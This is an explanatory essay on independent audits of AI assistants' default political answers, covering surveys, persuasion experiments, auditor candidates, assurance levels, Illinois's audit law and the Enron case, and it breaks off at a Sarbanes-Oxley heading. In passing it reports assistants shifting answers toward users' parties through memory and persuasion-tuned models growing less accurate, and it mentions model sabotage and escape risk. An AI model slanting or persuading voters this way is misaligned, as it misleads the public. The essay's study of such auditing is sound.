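# Independent audits of the default answers of AI assistants: who could audit, with what access, and on which questions

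## What default answers are and why audits of them are proposed

An AI assistant is a consumer product, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, that answers questions in ordinary language. People mostly use assistants to look things up and get work done, but they also ask about tariffs, abortion, candidates and polling places. An assistant's default answer is the reply it gives when the user has changed no settings and given no special instructions. A few companies shape these answers for a very large public, and outsiders can see little of how they do it. Researchers have therefore proposed independent audits, in which someone outside the company asks the assistant questions, compares the answers with a stated standard and reports the result.

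### The path of a question

Suppose a voter in Texas opens ChatGPT a few days before the November 2026 midterm elections, writes that the cost of living matters most to them, and asks, "Who should I vote for in the Senate race in Texas?" Several pieces of software process the question before an answer appears, and OpenAI can change any of them without telling the user.

The voter types into the interface, the app or website through which ordinary users reach an assistant. Even with memory switched off, the interface often sends the model the user's full name, rough location and some data on past usage along with the typed words, according to the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), a study from Princeton University. The interface also controls how the answer is displayed, for instance how prominently sources appear.

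Filters, which are separate programs, then check text on its way into the model and again on its way out. A filter may rewrite a request or block it, as Metaxa and Engler explain in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* (2026), so two products built on the same model can behave differently. If the company has put elections off limits, the voter gets a refusal, an answer that declines to address the question. Google did roughly this in 2024, when it restricted Gemini's responses about the elections in the United States and India.

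The company also adds a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that apply before every exchange and that users normally never see. A single line telling the model to avoid recommending candidates could turn advice on the Texas race into a comparison of two platforms. Metaxa and Engler cite research in which the wording of system prompts substantially changed outputs, and they say companies disclose such changes inconsistently. Memory then adds information the assistant has kept from the user's earlier conversations, such as an employer, a town or a complaint about rent.

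An assistant's answers are produced by a model, a trained system whose habits come partly from the text it learned from and partly from post-training, the later stage in which developers adjust its behaviour. Developers who expose a model to diverse viewpoints at that stage can get it to summarise several positions where it would otherwise have taken one. For a question about a current Senate race, the model may also use web search to fetch current pages, and the answer then depends on which pages came back that day. Chance also affects the wording, so a voter who asks the same question twice will get two different texts.

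The Princeton team measured how one of these layers, memory, affects political answers. In the last four days before the election, 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races let a browser extension put questions through their own accounts, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two judge models (AI models that score another model's answers) rated each answer's slant, the degree to which it favours one political side, on a scale from −3 (Democratic) to +3 (Republican). Because ChatGPT's answers vary even when the memory setting stays the same, the team subtracted the gap between answers under the same setting from the gap between answers under different settings. The difference was 0.12 standard deviations, about a tenth of a point on the seven-point scale. On average, memory moved answers towards the user's own party.

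That average is small and the analysis is preliminary, but some individual swings were large. A Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy got a neutral answer with memory off, but with memory on got one that recommended the Democratic candidate and that the judges scored at −3. Chance could account for part of any single swing. Only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice recommended a candidate outright, and most of the slant seemed to come from what the answers emphasised.

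Speaking of "the" default answer is therefore a simplification. Answers differ from person to person where memory is on by default, and they also vary by chance. An auditor who asks once from a new account sees only one of the answers that a user with no history might get. Many audits use the API, the connection through which software sends questions to a model, instead of the consumer product, and so bypass much of what the Texas voter's question went through.

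### Audits, company tests and monitoring

Companies already test how their own products handle politics, but their stated goals, collected by Metaxa and Engler, differ. Anthropic, which makes Claude, says it seeks "political even-handedness" and has released the automated test it uses. OpenAI says that ChatGPT "shouldn't have political bias in any direction" and looks mainly for objectivity. Meta wants its models to be able to articulate both sides of a contentious issue. These goals can conflict. An answer on tariffs that gave only the majority view among economists might pass a test of objectivity but fail a test of even-handedness. Some companies publish a model spec, a detailed description of how they want their models to behave, which outsiders can compare with the models' answers.

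Even when a company evaluates its own assistant carefully, it chooses the questions, the scoring rule and whether to disclose a bad result. Releasing the test, as Anthropic did, lets others rerun it, but they are still using the company's test unless they write their own questions. An audit in the strict sense is a check by an identified party, against a stated standard, that ends in a reported finding. It is independent if that party has no stake in the result, which is hard to arrange.

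Researchers often use the word "audit" more loosely, for any systematic questioning of a system from outside. The Princeton study, which calls itself a field audit, measured slant but set no level at which ChatGPT would fail. Monitoring means asking the same questions at regular intervals to detect change. Metaxa and Engler want it because assistants can change without notice.

### Who asks assistants about politics

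OpenAI reported more than 1 billion active users in July 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a Chinese news item from DoNews that relays Bloomberg's reporting, gives OpenAI's figures for early December as over 1.2 billion weekly users, of whom over 100 million pay. These are the company's own counts. If they are right, roughly eleven in twelve users have the free version, so an audit that tests only a paid account will not test the version most people use.

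Independent surveys cover the United States best. *Americans and AI 2026*, a Pew Research Center report (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), found that 49% of US adults used chatbots in February 2026 and that 24% did so daily. ChatGPT was the most widely used, with 44% of adults, followed by Gemini (24%), Microsoft's Copilot (17%), Meta AI (14%), xAI's Grok (8%) and Claude (6%).

Fewer people use chatbots for news. *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026) reports that 15% of US adults got news from chatbots at least sometimes in August 2026, up from 9% a year earlier. About 65% never did, and 1% named chatbots as their preferred way of getting news. Far more people see AI-written text without seeking it out. *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026) reports that 77% come across these summaries at least sometimes. There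 is less data for the rest of the world. *AI 챗봇 선거 정보, 틀린 답보다 빠진 답이 문제다* (Lee, 2026), a Korean blog post, cites press coverage of the *Digital News Report 2026* and says that an average of 10% of people worldwide use chatbots for news each week, and 14% in South Korea. These figures are third-hand, so they are only a rough indication.

*What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) describes work by the political scientist Jonathan Nagler on real queries to Grok and on conversations donated by ChatGPT users. Between 5% and 18% of the queries were political, depending on the dataset. Most were requests for facts, such as the date of an election, and far fewer were requests for a judgement, such as whom to vote for. Neither group of users is representative of the public, so these percentages cannot be generalised to ChatGPT's 1.2 billion users.

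Survey estimates of how many people ask AI about elections vary widely. In a Pew survey in October, 8% of US adults said they ask AI chatbots for election information, according to Van Green's *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (2026). The Algorithms+Elections Project cites alongside it a figure of 40% from the National Conference on Citizenship and the Carter Center. Other polls from the same year include one by Change Research, described in Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?*, and one in Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026).

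| Where the figure appears | Who answered | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van Green, October | US adults | Using chatbots for information about the 2026 elections | 8% |
| Caucus AI, May | Registered voters | Planning to seek political information from chatbots | 15% |
| Metaxa and Engler, poll from February | US voters | Very or somewhat likely to use chatbots to learn about candidates or elections | 39% |
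| Metaxa and Engler, poll from March | Americans | Having used AI to understand politics, at least rarely | 39% |
| Algorithms+Elections Project | US adults | Having used AI for election-related information | 40% |
| Verasight, April | US adults | Using chatbots to inform oneself about politics, other than "never" | about 44% |

The polls measure different things. Some cover what people are doing and others what they expect to do, which they may not end up doing. Questions about politics cover more than questions about one election, and "AI" is a wider term than "chatbot" and may lead people to count the summaries above their search results. The samples also differ. Change Research recruited registered voters through targeted advertisements and text messages, while Pew draws on a standing panel of randomly selected adults.

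Pew's surveys show how much a question's format can change the answer. In February 2026, Gottfried and colleagues asked chatbot users whether they ever used chatbots to get news, as one yes-or-no item in a list, and those who said yes made up 13% of all adults. In the August survey that Haner reports, people could choose "often", "sometimes", "rarely" or "never", and 35% chose an answer other than "never". Growth cannot explain that gap, because the equivalent figure was already 25% in 2025. Offering "rarely" seems to bring in people who would otherwise have said no. A similar effect probably explains much of the gap between 8% and 40%.

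*Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026), a local news report, gives the purposes of the 8% who deliberately used chatbots for a particular election. Of these, 76% looked for candidates' positions, 71% checked things they had heard elsewhere, and 40% wanted suggestions about how to choose whom to vote for. These shares are based on 427 people, with a margin of error of 5.7 points. I think the fact-checking matters most for the case for audits, because someone who uses an assistant to settle whether another source is right has no further check in mind.

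### Whether answers change political views

Potter, Lai and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Persuaders*, came fairly close to testing ordinary answers. During the 2024 presidential campaign, they had 935 registered US voters discuss Joe Biden and Donald Trump over five exchanges with a model that nobody had told to persuade them. Afterwards, about 20% of Trump's supporters supported him less, and Biden's lead in the sample had grown from 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points. Participants reported their views soon after the conversation, so the study doesn't show how much of this influence would last until a vote.

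Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*, randomly assigned people to talk with a model instructed to argue for one of the two leading candidates. Among about 2,300 Americans, the model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and the model arguing for Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, the shifts among opposition voters were around 10 points. These effects are larger than researchers usually find for video advertisements. Because the models were instructed to campaign, unlike default assistants, the results are better read as a sign of how persuasive the technology can be than as an estimate of the effect of default answers.

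A third study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), tested 19 models on 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 participants. Post-training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and changes to the prompt made them up to 27% more persuasive. Models persuaded mainly by making many factual claims, and the methods that made them more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. Companies therefore control the methods with the largest effects, and users cannot see them.

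Influence can also do good. Metaxa and Engler cite an experiment in which people who researched subjects such as immigration and climate change with a model gained as much political knowledge as people who used Google Search. In another experiment, models that supplied specific facts slightly reduced belief in false claims about elections. The concern behind audits is that a slight slant in the same direction across a very large number of conversations could matter even if not every answer persuaded and no single user noticed it. None of these experiments followed people through months of ordinary use to test this.

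### Are assistants public infrastructure?

Metaxa and Engler compare the present moment with the start of mass social media two decades ago. A stronger argument is that assistants are public infrastructure, like a telephone network, and that the public has a claim to know how well they work because so many people depend on them. Market concentration is another reason for this claim. About nine in ten American chatbot users use ChatGPT, so one company's change to one system prompt can reach most of them at once.

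Another reason to audit default answers is that people rely on them. Bode and Groome report tests by Kevin Greene of Princeton in which answers about when, where and how to vote were mostly accurate 92% to 95% of the time, and less often in Spanish than in English or Chinese. That error rate seems more serious when people are finding out whether they can vote than in casual conversation, and more serious still if one language group gets worse answers than others.

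The main reason given for audits is that outsiders cannot inspect the defaults. A reader can check what yesterday's newspaper printed, but nobody can find out what an assistant would have told a Texas voter last month unless someone asked at the time and kept the answer. Metaxa and Engler add that social media companies proved unreliable in supplying data to researchers, and they expect AI companies to be similarly tempted because the data could be used to criticize them.

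However, users of AI assistants can switch suppliers, unlike a water company's customers. The Pew figures for individual products add up to more than twice the share of adults who use any chatbot, so the typical user has tried about two. The suppliers also compete, and they differ in their stated aims and in how freely they answer. By this argument, a voter who dislikes one assistant's politics can use another, and variety among suppliers protects the public better than a common standard would. People may also rely on assistants less than the user counts suggest. Gallup found in May 2026 that only 7% of US adults relied on AI for news a great deal or a fair amount, according to Semafor's *Americans aren't using AI for news, poll finds* (2026).

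Another objection is based on free expression. If an answer is speech, a public body that decides what counts as a balanced answer is doing an editor's job, and calling the product infrastructure does not make that less troubling. The objection is strongest against laws that require assistants to answer in a certain way. It is much weaker against a university or newspaper that asks questions, scores the answers and publishes the scores, because that is also speech. Compulsory access for auditors falls somewhere between the two, and people who accept that answers are speech can disagree about it.

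Defenders of the infrastructure view reply that the threat of losing users disciplines a supplier only on qualities that users can judge. People mostly choose an assistant for searching and for work, and get its politics along with it. They do seem to notice some faults. Haner reports that 57% of Americans who ever get news from chatbots say they encounter inaccurate information at least sometimes. Slant through emphasis, the kind the Princeton team found, is harder to spot in one conversation because the user never sees the answer somebody else got. Nobody can tell from the usage figures how many users would leave over a slant if they could see it.

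## Choosing the auditor

Users can leave an assistant over slanted answers only if somebody shows them the slant, and many will judge the finding by who made it. The candidates are the AI company itself, commercial firms, non-profit evaluators, universities, newsrooms and public broadcasters, campaign groups, panels of users, and state bodies. No existing candidate meets all the requirements for a good auditor, which are to be independent of both the company and the government, know how to do the work, see the answers people really get, keep auditing for years, and convince readers of different politics.

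### The candidates compared

A company could audit its own assistant, which it knows better than anyone else does. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* describes a test of about 500 questions, with five questions from different political perspectives on each of 100 topics. The political scientist Andrew Hall, writing in Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture*, calls such tests serious but objects that OpenAI and Anthropic both use their own models as judges. A model may be unable to detect a slant that its own training produced. Hall's research with Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer also found that models' ratings often differ from those of ordinary Americans. The public also has little reason to trust a company's assessment of itself, even if it is accurate.

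Outsiders have commercial ties too. Forum AI, a start-up that rates chatbots on news, raised $3 million from investors that include the venture fund of Perplexity, which sells an AI search product, according to Axios' *Campbell Brown co-launches Forum AI* (2025). Some of Forum AI's experts hold shares in it. NewsGuard, which rates news sites, audited 168 election answers in September 2026. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports that 48.2% of them cited at least one partisan site posing as local news, and that NewsGuard sells labels for this problem. The Washington Post has a content partnership with OpenAI. Its article *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026) discloses the partnership and reports that ChatGPT's model gave only left-leaning arguments to nearly every question. The partnership doesn't seem to have softened the verdict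 in that case.

Non-profits and universities have fewer conflicts of interest, but they still have some. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) promotes audits of AI companies and plans some pilots, but does not aim to become a regular auditor. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage names its donors, says that none supplies a majority of its money, and lists offers of API credits from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Amazon. Hall discloses paid advisory work on unrelated matters for Meta and the investment firm a16z crypto.

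State bodies cannot be independent of government, and public broadcasters often depend on it for their money or their charters. But governments can also put pressure on private auditors. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) demanded documents from NewsGuard during an inquiry into whether advertisers had conspired against certain media. NewsGuard sued, and the FTC withdrew the demand, according to MediaPost's *FTC Withdraws Demand For Information From NewsGuard*. R Street Institute's *A First Amendment Win* points out that a merger condition still restricted the advertising group Omnicom's dealings with NewsGuard. After Media Matters, a left-leaning campaign group, reported in 2023 that advertisements on X were appearing beside pro-Nazi posts, X sued it, two state attorneys general served subpoenas, and the FTC opened an investigation, according to MediaPost's *FTC Media Matters Probe Likely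 Violates 1st Amendment, Judge Says*. Judges have been sympathetic to both organisations, but a small research group might not survive long enough to win.

An auditor may also lack the money or the incentive to keep auditing. Kahn (2026) reports in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* that AVERI had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted to cover 14 staff and two years of operation. Penn Mediated's *LLM Civic Discourse* warns that large studies of language models will sometimes cost more than researchers can afford, and suggests that institutions share the work. A newsroom has a large audience but little reason to rerun the same questions every month after it publishes the story.

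Few people understand both AI testing and auditing, and Kahn notes that AI companies make lucrative offers to those who do. Brundage proposes mixed teams drawn from audit firms, security testers, safety non-profits and universities. A team auditing political answers would also need someone who knows how to run a survey.

Panels of users have the best view of the product as people use it. In the Algorithms+Elections Project's study, the users who lent their accounts read every answer before sharing it and could hide any part. But a panel needs someone else to recruit it, write the questions and analyse the results, so it is better seen as a method that other auditors can use. State bodies and a few non-profits have had a different kind of access. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues report in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that government institutes in Britain and the United States found safety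 problems before models were released. They add that the non-profit METR reviewed Anthropic's own report on the risk of sabotage by its models, but none of this access concerned political answers.

Acceptance by both parties is the hardest quality for an auditor to acquire. Political Bytes' *AI Systems Show Ideological Bias, Lean Center-Left, New Report Finds* (2026) covers a study by the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to President Trump. The study's finding resembles Hall's and the Post's, but Democrats have an obvious reason to doubt it. Forum AI tries to avoid this problem by using prominent experts from both parties, including Larry Summers and Kevin McCarthy, according to TheWrap's *Ex-Meta Executive, CNN Anchor Campbell Brown Launches Forum AI*. Even criteria that treat both parties alike may not satisfy those who score badly. FIRE, the free-speech group representing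 NewsGuard in court, says low-scoring sites across the political spectrum have objected to NewsGuard's ratings.

Hall, Westwood and Grimmer instead had a representative sample of Americans judge the answers. Republicans saw more left-wing slant than Democrats did, but even Democrats saw it in three of the five major models. People of all political groups also gave higher quality ratings to answers that the sample considered unslanted. This is encouraging evidence that a finding about slant can convince both sides.

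| Candidate | Example | Who paid or stood behind it | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI company | OpenAI's 500-question test | OpenAI | Full access | Judges its own product |
| Commercial firm | Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench*, a test of 12,542 answers | Investors, including Perplexity's venture fund | Scale and speed | Needs customers |
| Non-profit | AVERI's planned audit pilots | Foundations, individual donors and an AI insurer | Distance from the companies | Short funding, no record on politics |
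| University | Survey by Hall, Westwood and Grimmer | The researchers; Hall has paid ties to Meta | Open methods, public raters | Cost of repeating the work |
| Newsroom | The Washington Post's test | The Post, a content partner of OpenAI | Large audience | Moves on to other stories |
| Campaign group | America First Policy Institute's study | The institute | Motivation to look for faults | Distrust from opponents |
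| User panel | Algorithms+Elections Project | Princeton University | Sees personalised answers | Needs another body to run it |
| State body | Model tests by the UK AI Security Institute | British taxpayers | Access before release | Ministers have a stake in the answers |

Almost any competent auditor that discloses its ties can audit questions with a checkable answer, such as a registration deadline, because readers can verify the result. The choice of auditor matters more when the audit measures slant. For that, a university team that collects answers through a user panel and asks a representative sample of people to rate them comes closest to meeting all the criteria, provided someone funds the work every year.

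### The frontier AI auditing proposal

Brundage and colleagues have written the most detailed plan for auditing AI companies. They work at more than two dozen organisations, some of which, such as METR, could expect work if companies adopted the plan. They describe an audit as a qualified party's systematic examination of an organisation's activities, records, technology and claims, which assures others that the organisation's statements are accurate or that it meets the relevant standards. "Frontier AI auditing" applies this to the safety and security of the most capable AI systems and requires an outside auditor with deep access to non-public information.

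An auditor verifies specific claims, for example that a company ran a certain test before release, and evaluates the company's systems and practices against a standard. None of the outside tests of political answers described above is an audit by this definition, because they all relied on what the public or a paying software developer can already see.

Audits differ in how much confidence they justify, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The costs are their rough estimates.

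| Level | Length | What the auditor sees | What the audit can catch | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several model versions through the API, with safety filters on and off; a few internal documents | Obvious dangers and glaring gaps | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Internal records, some training logs, staff interviews | Negligence, selective reporting of tests | $1 million or more |
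| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models from the inside, and any process or decision | Most concealment | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, unannounced inspections, several separate audit teams | Deliberate, well-funded deception | Several million dollars a year |

At AAL-1, the auditor takes most of what the company says on trust. At AAL-2, the auditor gathers direct evidence, reruns some of the company's tests, and checks that the model it examines is the one the public uses. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026, they considered the two higher levels not yet feasible.

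The proposed safeguards for independence become stricter at each assurance level. A lead auditor should hold no shares in the company, and an audit firm should not depend on one client for much of its revenue or sell consulting alongside audits. People who move between AI companies and audit firms should wait out a cooling-off period. Standard contracts would make it harder for companies to shop for a lenient auditor. Payment should never depend on the result, and at AAL-3 it should not come from the audited company. Auditors choose their own methods. The company may correct factual errors in a draft, and the auditor records the company's objections.

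### What political answers would require

The plan covers four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, failures of information security, and harms that arise as people interact with AI, such as emotional dependence. It does not list political slant, and it treats large-scale disinformation as something malicious users produce with a model. An assistant that sent thousands of voters to the wrong polling place might count as unintended behaviour. A slight slant across a billion conversations looks more like the "structural" risks, such as a gradual loss of skills, that Brundage and colleagues leave outside their design, though they say one could accept their approach and prefer a different scope.

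Verification would carry over most easily. An auditor with AAL-2 access could check whether a company's internal results on political bias support its public ones, and whether staff left out unfavourable tests. Evaluation is harder because, as Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) notes, there is no consensus on what counts as political bias.

The audit should also start from the consumer app, because a default answer affects nobody until a user receives it. Brundage and colleagues want to examine the whole company, including unreleased models and computing hardware, because a dangerous model can do harm before the public uses it. For default answers, the most useful internal record would be a dated log of changes to system prompts, filters, search sources and memory. Brundage and colleagues list these changes among the causes of "configuration drift", in which a finding goes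 out of date although the model stays the same. Inspecting hardware would add little, and access to the model's training would matter mainly if someone suspected the company of creating a slant on purpose.

Auditing for slant also requires different evidence from auditing for safety. A safety tester who gets a model to write working attack code even once has found something important, but one slanted answer proves very little because answers vary by chance. An auditor of slant needs to ask many ordinary questions repeatedly, and would learn less from the adversarial testing that safety auditors rely on.

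Although Brundage and colleagues want auditors free of political as well as commercial influence, most of their specific safeguards concern money and jobs. A lead auditor with no shares in OpenAI might still have spent ten years working for one political party. Auditors who assess answers to political questions would need to disclose campaign work, political donations and the politics of their funders, and a cooling-off period could apply to jobs with parties as well as companies.

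Audits of default answers would need much less secrecy than safety audits. Safety auditors publish shortened reports because the details might help an attacker or expose trade secrets. Anyone can obtain the default answers, so an auditor could publish them all, except for any personal information, and let critics rescore them.

The lowest level of assurance for political answers might require only outside questioning. The next level would add the log of changes and the company's confirmation of which version the auditor tested, and a higher one would add samples of real conversations without personal details. A university could afford the lowest level, but an AAL-1 audit of each of the six assistants in Pew's February survey would cost between $1.8 million and $3.6 million by Brundage and colleagues' estimate, and would provide little information about how answers changed afterwards.

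### Proposals made for political answers

In *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, a report for the conservative Manhattan Institute, Rozado (2025) calls for independent organisations to monitor AI systems continuously for political and other bias. They would publish their measurements so that users could choose between assistants and companies could correct faults. Rozado argues that it is not enough to rely on developers alone to make their models neutral.

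The proposal fits default answers much better than an AAL does, because it concerns what the public receives and treats change over time as normal. But it leaves open who would run these organisations and what they could demand from companies. Measurement is also a problem. Rozado combined four methods in the report, including a comparison with the vocabulary of members of Congress and a set of political-orientation tests, and acknowledges that any method is open to criticism and that a different mixture might have ranked the models differently. An organisation that published a single monthly score would be choosing the mixture of methods for everyone.

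Hall gives outside bodies a narrower role. They could certify evaluation methods and check companies' claims about their models, but they should leave companies free to handle disputed questions in different ways. Hall worries about an expert-driven "monoculture" around what counts as evidence or truth. Forum AI wants nearly the opposite, an "expert-driven infrastructure" in which senior figures define a good answer and AI judges apply their standard at scale. It reports that its judges reached 86% agreement with the experts' consensus. That figure measures how well the judges agree with the experts, so it doesn't help a reader who disagrees with the experts. Penn Mediated would have universities and civil society do the work and build open datasets over time, and Metaxa and Engler also want ongoing monitoring.

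### Whether Illinois's audit law reaches default answers

Illinois has made independent audits compulsory for some AI developers, but not to examine their assistants' default answers. The governor signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on July 6, 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that, from January 2028, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and a model trained with more than 10^26 operations must hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor checks whether the company has met its duties under the law, mainly to publish and follow a framework for managing "catastrophic risk".

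The Act defines that risk as a contribution to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must also involve expert help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes its developer's or user's control. An answer that favours one Senate candidate falls far short of that definition. The Illinois Senate's text of the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also excludes risks from information that people can find elsewhere in much the same form, as they can with most of what assistants say about politics.

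One provision comes closer, requiring developers to publish a report for each new model that lists its intended uses, supported languages and any generally applicable restrictions on its use. In the Senate's text, the audit covers this duty as well. If a company barred all election questions, it might have to list the ban, and an auditor might notice if it didn't, though it is unclear whether refusing certain questions counts as a restriction on use. Either way, the auditor would check the disclosure and have no reason to read the answers. The frontier AI laws in California and New York are just as narrow, and neither requires an independent audit, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

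Illinois's rules for auditors could still serve as a model. The auditor and the company may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the findings. The lead auditor signs the report, which names the staff involved and any conflicts of interest, and the company must publish a redacted copy within 30 days. A company that fails to have the audit done can face a penalty of $1 million the first time and $3 million after that (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). But the company chooses its own auditor, a practice that Brundage and colleagues say has repeatedly caused problems in other industries.

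### One recognised body or several opposed auditors

Auditors of political answers already contradict one another. In May 2026, Forum AI reported that Grok answers that failed its neutrality test leaned right four times as often as left. In June, Schaul reported a Post test in which Grok cited left-leaning arguments more often than right-leaning ones on average. The same test found ChatGPT's model almost uniformly left-leaning, but Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT mostly wrote neutral and balanced texts on Swedish issues.

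These auditors are not known to be political opponents. They used different questions, tasks and scoring rules, one studied another country, and the companies may have updated their models between the audits. A reader cannot tell which of these differences caused the disagreement.

A conservative institute and a progressive one could agree on a common protocol that set the questions, the dates and the scale, and then separately score the same file of answers. Partisans would find it hard to dismiss a result that both institutes reached, and readers could look up any answers the two scored differently. The survey by Hall, Westwood and Grimmer suggests that the two would agree fairly often.

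The scheme's worst weakness is that the political fight would move to the protocol, because whoever picks the questions can influence the result before anyone scores an answer. Auditors with a cause may also score strategically once companies start to respond to the scores, and a company could quote whichever auditor scored it more favorably. A pair of opposing auditors also suits American politics better than that of most other countries. The Chalmers team, for example, compared answers with the positions of all the parties in Sweden's parliament, and a left-wing and a right-wing auditor would not represent all of those positions.

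A single recognised body would avoid some of these problems. It could keep the same questions for years, retain trained staff and negotiate access once for everybody. However, while the FTC's campaign against NewsGuard did not stop others from rating sources, similar pressure on the only recognised auditor could stop the work altogether. Brundage and colleagues want a broad pool of auditors partly for this reason. Hall's worry about a monoculture also applies most strongly here, since every company could end up aiming for the sole auditor's idea of balance.

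The two arrangements suit different parts of the work. Collecting answers requires consistency and fairly little political judgement, so one body could do it, keep the archive and handle relations with the companies. It could also mark factual answers by itself. Scorers' political outlooks matter when they judge slant, so that work would justify the extra cost of several teams with declared politics, alongside a representative sample of the public. Someone would still have to decide which outlooks get a team, but publishing all the answers would make that decision less important, because any group left out could score the answers too.

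## Paying and supervising the auditor: what finance shows

Collecting and scoring answers costs money, and whoever supplies it may influence the result. Finance has long dealt with this problem, sometimes badly.

### How an audit of accounts works

A listed (publicly traded) company writes its own accounts. In publishing them, its managers make claims that auditors call assertions. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) supervises the firms that audit US listed companies and writes auditing standards. *AS 1105*, its standard on audit evidence, lists several kinds of assertion, including existence (the assets are real), completeness (the accounts leave nothing out) and valuation (the amounts are appropriate).

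An auditor cannot check every transaction, so they have to decide how large an error must be to matter. PCAOB's *AS 2105* (2010) uses the Supreme Court's test, under which a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would have thought it significantly changed the overall picture.

Auditors usually turn this into a sum of money, often about 5% of pre-tax profit. For a company with sales of $2 billion and a profit of $100 million, that is $5 million. The auditor compares a sample of recorded sales with contracts, delivery notes and bank receipts. If the sample overstates sales by 0.1%, the projected error for the year is $2 million, which leaves some room for an unrepresentative sample. If it overstates them by 0.4%, the projected error is $8 million, and the auditor will want the accounts corrected. If the company refuses, the auditor states what is wrong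 in the audit opinion.

A clean opinion gives "reasonable assurance", but not certainty, that the accounts contain no material error. The auditor must also evaluate whether the accounts as a whole are "presented fairly", a duty the PCAOB clarified in a new standard published in the Federal Register (2024). Most of these elements could have a counterpart in an audit of default answers.

| Element | Company accounts | Default answers |
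|---|---|---|
| Assertion | Sales were $2 billion | Fewer than 2% of answers about voting deadlines are wrong |
| Completeness | No debts left out | No language, free version or unfavourable internal test left out |
| Standard | National or international accounting rules | The company's model spec, or a standard that the auditor publishes |
| Sample | Invoices and payments | Repeated answers to a fixed question set |
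| Outside evidence | Banks and customers | Election offices for facts; only people's judgements for slant |
| Materiality | Matters to a reasonable investor | Matters to a voter |
| Opinion | The accounts present the company fairly | The answers met the standard between two dates |

Suppose an auditor tests the claim about voting deadlines with 400 independent answers and finds four errors. The observed error rate is 1%, but at the usual 95% confidence level the true rate could be as high as 2.3%, so the auditor could not confirm the claim. Ten errors in 1,000 answers would also be 1%, but the upper limit would fall to 1.7%, and the auditor could confirm the claim. The auditor would still have to check where the errors were. If all ten were in Spanish, the average would hide a serious failure for Spanish speakers.

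AI companies rarely make assertions this precise. Brundage and colleagues suggest treating system cards, in which companies describe a model's properties and risks, as the equivalent of financial statements, but also find that companies' safety claims are often too vague to verify. Political claims are often too vague as well. For example, OpenAI's statement that ChatGPT shouldn't have political bias in any direction sets no threshold, so it is hard to say what result would contradict it.

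### Enron and Arthur Andersen

Investors rely on the auditor's opinion, but the company pays for it. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) points out that in many industries the audited firm chooses the auditor, pays it and receives its report. The EU's Digital Services Act also makes large platforms pay for their own audits. An auditor who objects too often may lose the client. The resulting bias need not be conscious. The paper cites work by the psychologist Max Bazerman and others suggesting that auditors cannot stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests.

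Enron, an energy trading company in Houston, used partnerships it controlled to keep debts and losses out of its accounts. Arthur Andersen, then one of the world's five largest audit firms, approved those accounts. Enron paid Andersen $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, according to Brundage and colleagues. They see one problem in Andersen auditing work it had helped to design, and another in its internal incentives, which rewarded keeping the client happy.

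In February 2001, Andersen partners met to discuss whether to keep Enron as a client. They noted that its fees could reach $100 million a year, and they kept it. Carl Bass, an in-house expert, had objected to some of Enron's accounting, and soon after the meeting Andersen removed him from Enron matters because Enron had complained. As regulators began to ask questions, Andersen employees shredded Enron documents. Enron went bankrupt that December, and in June 2002 a jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005 because the judge had misdirected the jury, but by then Andersen had lost its clients and nearly all of its 85,000 staff.

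An AI testing firm could easily end up in Andersen's position. A company that wants its assistant to seem less partisan might hire specialists to write test questions and suggest changes to the system prompt, then ask the same specialists to certify the result. Few people have these skills, which makes it more likely that the same people will do both jobs.

### The Sarbanes-Oxley Act

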